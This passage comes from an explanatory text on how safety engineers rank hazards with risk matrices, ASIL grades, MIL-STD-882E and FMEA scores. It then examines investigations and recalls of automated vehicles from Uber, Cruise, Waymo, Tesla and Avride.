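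Boeing had some evidence that the outcome depended on how quickly the pilots responded. According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result catastrophic. The permitted failure rate for a "catastrophic" hazard is 10,000 times lower than for a "major" one. A catastrophic rating would also have ruled out relying on one sensor, because designers may not let any single failure cause a catastrophe.

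The C2 rating for the car with an attentive driver has the same weakness. It may be right if the driver is watching the road and the only fault is a missing brake command. To test it properly, the car maker would have to reproduce the whole fault, including any false warnings, and use drivers who have had weeks of uneventful automated driving.

### Medical devices: severity and an acceptance matrix

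Medical-device makers rate the harm and the probability of that harm, with the chance that a patient notices and recovers already included in P2. ISO 14971 leaves the classes to the manufacturer. ISO's guidance offers a five-level severity scale as an example:

- **Negligible:** inconvenience or temporary discomfort.
- **Minor:** a temporary injury that needs no medical intervention.
- **Serious:** an injury that needs medical or surgical intervention.
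- **Critical:** permanent impairment or irreversible injury.
- **Catastrophic:** death.

The manufacturer then draws up a risk matrix, a grid of severity against probability, and decides in advance what each cell means. The matrix below is an invented example, with probabilities given per use. "OK" means the risk is acceptable, "Reduce" means the manufacturer must look for further safeguards, and "No" means the risk is unacceptable.

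| Probability of harm | Negligible | Minor | Serious | Critical | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 1,000 or more | Reduce | No | No | No | No |
| Probable: 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | OK | Reduce | No | No | No |
| Occasional: 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | OK | Reduce | Reduce | No | No |
| Remote: 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | OK | OK | Reduce | Reduce | No |
| Improbable: under 1 in a million | OK | OK | OK | Reduce | Reduce |

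The insulin pump from the earlier calculation causes an episode of low blood sugar once in 10,000 uses. Of every 1,000 episodes, 19 end in a minor injury and one in death. The probability of a minor injury is therefore 1.9 in a million per use, which is remote and acceptable. The probability of death is

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000 per use,

which is improbable, but the matrix still tells the maker to look for further safeguards. The rival pump, which causes as many injuries but only minor ones, passes.

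As with the chatbot's answers about insulin, the rank also depends on the unit of likelihood. If one "use" is one day of wearing the pump, a patient who wears it all year has about a 36 in a million risk of death. That risk would be occasional and unacceptable in a matrix that applied the same boundaries per year.

Dividing a hazard into smaller ones can also lower its rank. Suppose 50 faults could each kill a patient with a probability of one in two million per use. Each fault would rank as improbable, but their combined probability is about one in 40,000, which ranks as occasional. This is a good reason for ISO 14971's requirement that manufacturers judge the overall residual risk as well as the individual hazards. If a risk remains unacceptable and no further safeguard is practicable, the manufacturer may still argue that the medical benefit outweighs it.

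Severity classes in other scales depend on more than the injury. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, adapted a scale from Britain's National Health Service in which 4 to 15 extra days in hospital is medium severity and a longer stay is high severity. The top class covers both death and effects on a large number of patients, so an engineer who reads that rank cannot tell whether the fault kills one person or mildly harms thousands.

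### Ranking without a failure probability

All of this requires a probability, and for software there may be no defensible way to get one. The US Department of Defense's 2012 system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (current edition *MIL-STD-882E Change 1*, 2023), addresses this problem. For hazards in general, it uses a matrix of severity and probability. Severity runs from negligible, with no lost working day, to catastrophic, which includes death and permanent total disability. Probability runs from frequent to improbable. Together they give a risk level of high, serious, medium or low. For instance, a catastrophic hazard is high risk if its probability is occasional and medium risk if it is improbable.

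According to the standard, severity and probability are not enough to assess the risk from software. It describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine, and historical data cannot supply it because most software is specific to one application. Analysts instead combine the severity of the possible accident with how much control the software has over the hardware to get a number from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most scrutiny.

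| Control that the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing else can reliably step in to prevent the accident | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: independent safeguards have time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: something else must complete the command, and there are independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it informs an operator, who need not act to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
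| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor testing.

A model that commands an insulin pump can kill, so it belongs in the first column. With no independent safeguard, its index is 1. Adding a separate dose limit and an alarm moves it down a row, but the index is still 1. If the model only proposes a dose, the patient has to confirm it and independent backups check the result, the index is 2. A program that only displays a glucose trend, which the patient need not act on, has an index of 3. This scheme gives less credit for human supervision than ASIL does. Under ASIL, an attentive driver lowered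 the rating of the missed-pedestrian hazard from D to C, but here a catastrophic hazard stays at index 1 even when a safeguard has time to act.

This approach suits AI because analysts can establish the degree of control from how the product uses the model, without knowing how often the model is wrong. The rating also still applies after retraining, because a new version of the dosing model may make more, fewer or different mistakes but still controls the same pump. Khlaaf recommends the military standard as a basis for AI risk assessment for a related reason: it covers the behaviour of the whole system, not only broken parts.

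The scrutiny transfers less well, because a model's code does not reveal what the model has learned. Khlaaf points out that static analysis, which checks code without running it, and formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, do not carry over to such models, and that equivalent methods are missing or still in development. Slides from a 2023 conference of NDIA, a US defence-industry association, state that the standard contained no guidance on machine learning and was under revision. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) describes a more general gap, that the military standard gives little guidance on which safeguards each level of risk calls for, and proposes using the car standard alongside it.

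The standard partly makes up for this by requiring engineers who do not complete the tasks for index 1 to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk. A team that cannot analyse a neural network therefore cannot use an optimistic guess about its failure rate instead.

The EU AI Act (2024) also classifies AI systems without estimating a probability. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm, much as ISO does, but sorts systems by their use. It bans some practices. A system is high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, or a safety component of such a product. A system is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if it serves a sensitive purpose on the Act's list, such as managing critical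 infrastructure or sorting emergency patients. Two dosing models for the same kind of device thus fall into the same class even if one errs a hundred times as often. The provider of a high-risk system estimates probability and severity afterwards, as part of the risk management the Act requires. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

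### The risk priority number and its replacement

The score that FMEA teams have traditionally used to rank the rows of their table is the risk priority number (RPN):

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection.

Each factor runs from 1 to 10. Occurrence measures how often the cause of the failure arises. Detection measures how likely the maker's tests are to miss the problem before the product reaches a customer, so a 10 means they will almost certainly miss it.

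An insulin pump might have two faults. One is a software error that can double a dose, which may kill (severity 10). Its cause arises moderately often (occurrence 5), and the factory's tests nearly always catch it (detection 2). The other is a loose connection that makes the screen flicker, which is a nuisance (severity 2). It arises equally often (occurrence 5), and the tests don't check for it (detection 10).

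Doubled dose: 10 × 5 × 2 = 100

Flickering screen: 2 × 5 × 10 = 100

A team that works down the list by RPN would give the two the same priority, because RPN treats the scores as quantities. They are ranks, and a severity of 10 isn't five times a severity of 2 in any measurable sense. Krisper objects that multiplying such ranks has no meaning, and that FMEA puts annoyances, lost functions and threats to safety on one severity scale. The products are also uneven, since the 1,000 possible combinations of scores yield only 120 different numbers.

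Krisper also asks why a hazard should count as less severe because someone can detect it. This objection is too strong for manufacturing faults. If tests remove 99 of every 100 defective pumps, fewer patients get one, and the risk is lower. The objection has more force for a learned model, because every copy has the same weakness. A test before release finds it in all of them or in none, so a low detection score is only as reliable as the team's belief that its tests include the situation that exposes the weakness.

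In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group, a US trade body, and the German car industry association VDA published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority. Teams still assign the three scores, but they look up the combination in a table that rates its priority as high, medium or low. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. The doubled dose (10, 5, 2) is rated high priority, and the flickering screen (2, 5, 10) is rated low. When the priority is high, the team has to find an improvement or document why the existing controls are adequate.

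Action Priority removes the worst of these ties, but not all. If the doubled dose were rarer and harder to detect (10, 2, 5) and the flicker very common (2, 10, 5), both would have an RPN of 100 and a medium priority. Because there are only three grades for 1,000 combinations, some dissimilar faults will get the same grade. The handbook presents the grade as a priority for action and not as a measure of risk, which is a more modest claim than many users made for the RPN.

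### Cox's case against risk matrices

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, published the best-known criticism of risk matrices in 2008, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, often less than a tenth. It gives the same rank to risks of very different size, and it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. It also doesn't show how much a remedy would cost or how much risk it would remove, so it is not enough to decide how to spend a budget.

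Krisper repeats one of Cox's examples, which uses an earlier edition of the military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both are frequent, so the size of each spill decides the rank. The ounce is negligible and comes out as a medium risk, while the 10 pounds come out as a high risk. But the small leak loses

5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week,

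more than five times as much as the leak that ranks above it.

ASIL grades can also rank the more dangerous fault lower. Suppose two faults could each kill a cyclist. The first matters at roundabouts, which make up 9% of driving time, and 9% of drivers would fail to avert the collision. It is rated S3, E3 and C2, which sum to 8 and give a grade of B. The second matters on open streets, which make up 11% of driving time, but only 1.1% of drivers would fail to avert the collision. It is rated S3, E4 and C2, which sum to 9 and give a grade of C. Multiplying exposure by the share of drivers who fail gives 0.81% for the roundabout fault and 0.12% for the open-street fault. If both faults occur equally often, the roundabout fault would kill nearly seven times as many people despite its lower grade. This can happen because each exposure and controllability class spans a factor of about ten, and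 the roundabout fault is near the top of both its classes while the open-street fault is near the bottom of both.

Errors like these can occur even when frequency and severity are unrelated. Cox's most serious criticism concerns hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that worse harms are rarer. Vatanpour and colleagues describe his example, which uses a matrix with two classes for probability and two for severity. The following version applies it to injuries in a warehouse with mobile robots. A yearly probability above 50% counts as high, as does a hospital stay longer than 50 days. The risk is low if both are low and medium if only one is high.

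| Injury | Probability per year | Days in hospital | Expected days per year | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep cut | 65% | 10 | 6.5 | Medium |
| Broken leg | 35% | 40 | 14 | Low |
| Spinal injury | 10% | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |

The broken leg has the lowest rank but more than twice the expected harm of either of the others. In all three cases, the probability in per cent and the days in hospital add up to 75. Among hazards with that total, those ranked low cause more than 12.5 expected days in hospital a year, and those ranked medium cause fewer. Ranking one of the medium hazards above one of the low ones is therefore always wrong, while a coin toss would be right half the time. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, repeats his description of the matrix as "worse than useless" in this situation.

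Vatanpour and colleagues think severity and likelihood are likely to be negatively correlated in practice, because people have already worked to make the most serious harms rare. The same is probably true of a mature automated car, which may brake for no reason every few weeks but fail to brake for a pedestrian only once in many years.

### What the defenders answer

Cox built his example to make the matrix fail. Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on real hazards, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 for 12 infections and contaminants that a blood transfusion can transmit. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), but the matrix still put the hazards in a sensible order, and those it ranked medium had higher calculated risks than those it ranked low. Calculated risks within the low class varied a thousandfold, from 0.003 to 3. The matrix ranked hazards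 in the wrong order only after the researchers added four artificial ones to fill a gap in the data. Two of these, with risks of 0.21 and 0.5, were ranked medium, while a real virus with a risk of 3 was still ranked low.

The comparison covers only twelve hazards and depends on severity values that the researchers chose themselves. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and the much milder Epstein–Barr virus 100. Since Epstein–Barr virus was present in 90% of donors and HIV in one in a million, multiplying frequency by severity makes Epstein–Barr the greater risk by a factor of 900. Someone who considers HIV a million times as bad as Epstein–Barr would rank HIV as the greater risk. The "true" risk that Cox uses to test a matrix can therefore contain a value judgement as large as any in the matrix itself.

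Defenders mostly accept the mathematics and argue for more careful use. Julian Talbot (2018) concedes that people who are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda can produce misleading ratings with a matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues value the discussion a matrix starts among staff about what could go wrong, and want its results to inform decisions without determining them. They also note that they have no workable alternative where nobody knows the frequencies. Wolters Kluwer quotes Cox himself as allowing that matrices can be very useful when probability and consequence rise together.

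Some of the errors are avoidable. Classes that each span a factor of ten work well for hazards whose frequencies differ by a factor of a million, and a matrix whose cells are calculated by multiplying stated values ranks hazards better than one that a committee has coloured by intuition. The ASIL example shows that even a calculated matrix misranks some hazards in neighbouring cells. In the warehouse, where all the hazards were of similar size, these mistakes were so frequent that the ranks were useless.

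Krisper would replace matrices with a simulation in which analysts estimate a range for each quantity and a computer draws many random values from those ranges to show how the total risk varies. This is clearly better for a hazard like the insulin overdose, where the estimate ran from 0.2 to 20 injuries a year, because a single matrix cell cannot express that uncertainty. But analysts must be able to justify the ranges, and for a learned model in a new setting, the only failure-rate range they can justify may be wide enough to cover the whole likelihood scale.

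Cox's argument is strongest against using a matrix to choose between hazards in neighbouring cells, where budget disputes tend to occur, and much weaker against using one to separate a likely death from an unlikely bruise. A team can reasonably use the matrix for that first sort, then work out the numbers, with their ranges, for any hazard that could kill or that lies close to a boundary. If the team has no numbers, it is better to base the rank on how much control the software has, as in the military standard, than on an invented probability.

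## Investigations and recalls of automated vehicles

When an automated car injures someone, investigators can use its recorded data to reconstruct the events that led to the injury, often to within a tenth of a second. In the United States, two federal agencies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of selected accidents and recommends changes, but it does not assign blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order a manufacturer to recall a defective product. Manufacturers usually carry out recalls of automated cars by updating their software.

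### Uber in Tempe: a pedestrian without a history

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a spot without a crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

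| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and driving along the next lane by turns |
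| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; the software sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
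| 0.02 | 39.0 | (none) | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the woman when she was about 350 feet away, which left plenty of time to stop. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate her direction and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted for a moment, the software predicted that she would continue along her traffic lane rather than walk in front of the car.

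Uber's rules for emergency braking used up most of the remaining time. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. It then held off braking for one second, to check for a false alarm or let the operator take over, but did not alert the operator when that second began. Uber had designed it to brake hard after the delay only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have softened the impact.

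At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Police found that it could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 g, enough to stop it from 43.2 mph in just under 21 metres. If it had started braking then, and the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, a rough calculation shows that it would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39 mph, with an eighth of the energy. The Volvo was capable of braking that hard, but Uber did not allow its software to do so.

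The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed, but it supports the NTSB's finding that switching the system off removed a layer of protection.

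The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash. Engineers should not use the label "probable cause" to decide what to repair. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but software that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions might have prevented it too, and Uber could change the software for every car at once.

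After the crash, Uber made that change and also allowed hard braking to soften an impact. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB the new software would have recognised the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is good evidence that Uber fixed the failure in this crash, but weaker evidence that the software would handle other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers already knew the right answer when they ran the test.

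### Cruise in San Francisco: a wrong inference after the impact

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and moments later a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

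The woman had walked against the signal, across the Cruise car's lane and into the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. Both cars were accelerating towards the crosswalk on a green light. At 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, its software predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider collisions between other road users. About two seconds after this prediction, the Nissan struck her in view of the Cruise car's camera. The software then tracked her only intermittently.

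The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of the car, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent found that the car would have missed her if it had begun braking at that moment. This is plausible because a car braking at 0.9 g from 18.4 mph stops in about 3.8 metres, which leaves a third of a second for the brakes to respond. But the car sped up slightly and sent its first braking command half a second after she entered the lane. It hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped with her underneath.

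Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company had programmed its cars to stay put after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In this case the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it ordered the car to pull over. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping.

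Koopman attributes the wrong inference to how the software located an impact, which relied on the objects it had been tracking just before. By then its track of the woman was unreliable, and the car's own body largely hid her from its laser sensors. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them. The software never recognised that a person was under the car. It stopped the car because her body eventually made a wheel spin, which it treated as a problem with the car's movement. Otherwise the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

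Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was a performance limitation. It arose from a safety measure, pulling over to lower the risk of another crash. Engineers call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term means only a stable stop, and the risk of getting there can be high. Analysts who count such a manoeuvre as reducing risk should also consider what happens if the car performs it after a collision that makes it dangerous.

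Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) identifies two precautions that could have prevented the dragging: requiring remote confirmation before a car moves after hitting a pedestrian, and keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology is still in development. Waiting for confirmation would sometimes leave a car blocking traffic for a minute or two, which is acceptable when someone may be underneath it.

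Regulators had trouble learning about the dragging. Cruise (2024) published the law firm's findings in a filing with a California regulator. More than 100 employees knew of the dragging by the morning after the crash. Staff who briefed officials that day did not mention it. They tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing it. The firm found no proof of an intent to mislead, though it interviewed only people on Cruise's side. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks later. Investigators depend on the manufacturer for most of the data about an automated car, so even a detailed timeline can omit a vital step.

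### Waymo in Santa Monica: the right speed near a school

On 23 January 2026, an empty robotaxi from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between that car and a large SUV ahead of it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, gives the Waymo's speed as 17 mph before it braked. The girl fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

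The car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, Waymo said in a statement that KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes. Waymo also claims, on the basis of a computer model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of a moving car rises with the square of its speed, so the two impacts would differ by a factor of

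(14 / 6)² ≈ 5.4.

If the claim is right, a human driver's car would have been going 14 mph at impact instead of 6, with more than five times the energy. Injury risk doesn't rise in exact proportion to energy, but a child is much more likely to be badly hurt at the higher speed.

The model can show that the car reacted quickly, but not that it was driving at the right speed. If the hypothetical human driver also approached at 17 mph, the comparison leaves out the possibility that a careful driver would have been going slower. The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but the site was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, a distance that a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds.

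Two miles an hour could have made the difference. Braking over a given distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. On Waymo's figures, that amount was

17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9.

A car that approached at 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance would have stopped before it reached the girl. This is only a rough check, because a slower car would have arrived later, when she was at a different point in her run. By this check, the approach speed mattered at least as much as the reaction.

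NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January, five days after the crash. According to the opening notice, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution, given that it was near a school at drop-off time and young pedestrians were present. The notice mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A human driver could read those as signs that a child might run out, even with no child in view. NHTSA will also examine how Waymo's software is meant to behave around schools, which could matter for every school on Waymo's routes.

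### Tesla: when the driver is meant to supervise

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but unlike a robotaxi, it requires a driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using it hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and found at least 13 in which people died. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, long enough for an attentive driver to brake or steer away.

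Each of these crashes happened because the software failed to respond to a hazard and the driver, who was supposed to catch such failures, then failed to catch it. The operator in Tempe had failed in the same way. The NTSB attributed her inattention to "automation complacency", which is a reason to doubt any controllability rating that assumes an attentive driver.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them an update with stronger measures to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. One of its concerns was that drivers could choose whether to turn on part of the remedy and could easily turn it off.

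### What one crash says about frequency

The Tempe crash would have been hard to predict from Uber's earlier record. The NTSB lists 37 crashes and other incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode in the 18 months before the crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. The test fleet had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. A manager who ranked hazards by these counts would have worked on rear-end collisions first, although the cars already could not predict the path of someone crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

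A reconstruction can show how an injury happened, but estimating the injury rate also requires knowing how often cars were in similar situations without hurting anyone. The law firm's report for Cruise repeats the company's statement that the October crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain. If such crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 0.9 million miles to one in 200 million.

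Cruise's recall report gives a narrower estimate, that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise reached this range after three weeks of searching past driving data and running simulations. The range may be reasonable, but Cruise does not show the calculation. The result also depends on how realistically the simulations reproduced a person lying in front of a car, and Cruise had already missed a weakness of the same kind in testing once.

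NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the Cruise case, draws on a larger set of events. Cruise identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these were collisions, three of which involved an injury. These counts are hard to reconcile with the company's earlier claim unless the two used different definitions or periods. About one reported conflict in 220 ended in a collision, but this ratio depends heavily on what Cruise counted as a conflict, and it still gives no rate per mile.

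Cases also enter the record because someone noticed them. Regulators and the press notice a crash involving a child near a school, but when a car brakes late on an empty street, the only record is a log file. Counting the causes in published investigations would therefore overstate the share of dramatic failures. A case is most useful to engineers as proof that a particular chain of events is possible, which is reason enough to search the rest of the fleet's data for the early steps of that chain.

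### How NHTSA weighs frequency and severity

NHTSA receives far more reports of possible defects than it can investigate. In 2019, it received 75,267 consumer complaints and opened 37 new investigations, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Manufacturers began most of that year's 966 recalls without an NHTSA investigation. Robotaxis have no private owners to complain about them, so NHTSA relies more on a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes. A report under that order prompted the Santa Monica investigation.

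To decide which problems deserve an investigation, NHTSA's staff use risk matrices. Some are specific to one type of hazard, such as loss of steering. The agency published this generic example, with frequency rising from level 1 to level 5:

| Can the driver notice the fault? | Possible injury | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly or not at all | Severe or fatal | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
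| Poorly or not at all | Moderate | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Reasonably well | Severe or fatal | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Reasonably well | Moderate | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Not considered | Minor | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

Frequency here is the normalised rate of incidents observed over a set period, unlike the exposure classes behind an ASIL grade. The ranking also depends heavily on whether someone can notice the fault, so a possibly fatal fault that causes a warning light or a strange noise ranks below a moderate one that gives no warning. This makes sense for worn brakes, because the owner can take the car to a garage. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to notice a warning, so most of its faults belong in the first two rows.

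The rating also depends on which injury the staff consider. The Santa Monica case would be green if they rated the injury that happened, because there was one incident and the harm was minor. If they rated the injury a car could cause a running child, the case would be in the top row, where the lowest frequency is yellow and the next is red. NHTSA has not published its rating. But it calls the matrices tools for deliberation, and its decision to open a case within days suggests that it gave more weight to the possible injury than to the bruises.

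NHTSA seems to have given more weight to frequency in the case of Avride, a company that runs robotaxis with Uber in Texas. Jones reports in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that the agency opened an investigation after 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas that damaged property and caused one minor injury. Avride's cars changed lanes improperly, responded poorly to other vehicles and hit stationary objects, including a dumpster. The cars had safety monitors aboard, but only one crash report mentions a monitor trying to intervene.

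Sixteen crashes are much better evidence of a recurring fault than one. They are not enough to calculate a rate, because the number of miles is missing and some of the crashes involved other drivers turning into the robotaxis. They are also little help in estimating the worst injury the fault could cause. A car that hits a dumpster at walking pace may have a minor problem with parking, or it may be unable to detect some large objects at any speed. Until NHTSA's engineers work out which it is, the single minor injury is weak evidence of how severe the fault is.

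An investigation usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the manufacturer for data and compares it with other reports. If questions remain, the agency moves to an engineering analysis, which can include its own tests. It may then ask for a recall and, if the manufacturer refuses, order one. The law requires a recall when a defect creates an "unreasonable" risk of a crash, or of death or injury in a crash, but sets no numerical threshold for that risk. A manufacturer must report a safety defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, that the defect existed.

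Most cases end before NHTSA makes a formal finding, because the manufacturer agrees to a recall. This gets cars repaired sooner, but the recall may cover less than the investigation did. NHTSA opened the Cruise case to find out whether the cars were careful enough around pedestrians. Cruise's recall dealt only with what a car does after a collision, not with the late braking or the failure to foresee the Nissan's collision with the woman. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had gone out of business and its software was no longer running on public roads, so nobody had to determine whether the cars had been careful enough.

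### School buses: a repair that did not hold

A company that issues a recall claims that a fault will stop occurring after a certain date, and anyone can check that claim. Waymo's trouble with school buses has become the clearest test of this. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, close to where students were getting off.

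NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October over robotaxis that drove around stopped school buses. *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (CBS News, 2025) reports that by December the Austin school district had counted 20 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and schools in Atlanta knew of six. Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November, but the Austin district announced on 1 December that the company had just received its 20th citation. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while students were getting on and off buses until the problem was solved, and Waymo refused.

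Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles that December for a fault that its November update was supposed to have fixed. Early in 2026, School Transportation News reported that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing Austin's school buses after several attempted fixes. Several months after the recall, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a remedy works. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, which was that "a majority of incidents" had occurred after the date of the remedy.

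The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo cars passed 20 stopped buses in the three months before the update and 30 in the twelve months after it. The monthly rate would have fallen from 6.7 to 2.5, and the rate per mile would have fallen further if the fleet grew in the meantime. To measure the update's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars encountered in each period.

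The incidents show that the repair was incomplete, whatever their rate. Waymo responded to the widening investigation by citing its overall rate of injury crashes, which it says is much lower than that of human drivers. That rate is an average over all driving, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safe near school buses. They could be dangerous there even if they are safer than human drivers almost everywhere else.

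An incident in Austin suggests that a software update might not be enough. According to NTSB, the car sent a remote assistant a query about whether a school bus with active signals was in view. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car passed the bus. A better camera model would not necessarily prevent this, because the system had already referred the question to a person. Waymo would have to change the question, the view that the assistant receives or the weight that the software gives to the answer. Remote confirmation could have spared the woman under the Cruise car in San Francisco, but the remote assistant made the error in Austin, so engineers who use a person as a safeguard have to estimate how often that person will be wrong.

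Waymo could test a new repair by counting how often its cars stop correctly for school buses. If the cars failed at one bus in 500 before the update (an invented figure), Waymo would need about 1,500 correct stops in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate had fallen at all. A large fleet can make that many stops quickly, but the cars' logs may leave out buses that the software never recognised. A count by the schools does not depend on the software, so the district's records are valuable even though they are less detailed.

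### Construction zones: a ban without an injury

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars in Arizona and California repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes a ride in May in which the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, and police chased it. One of the two passengers thought they were going to die. Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in four metropolitan areas and, in June, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles.

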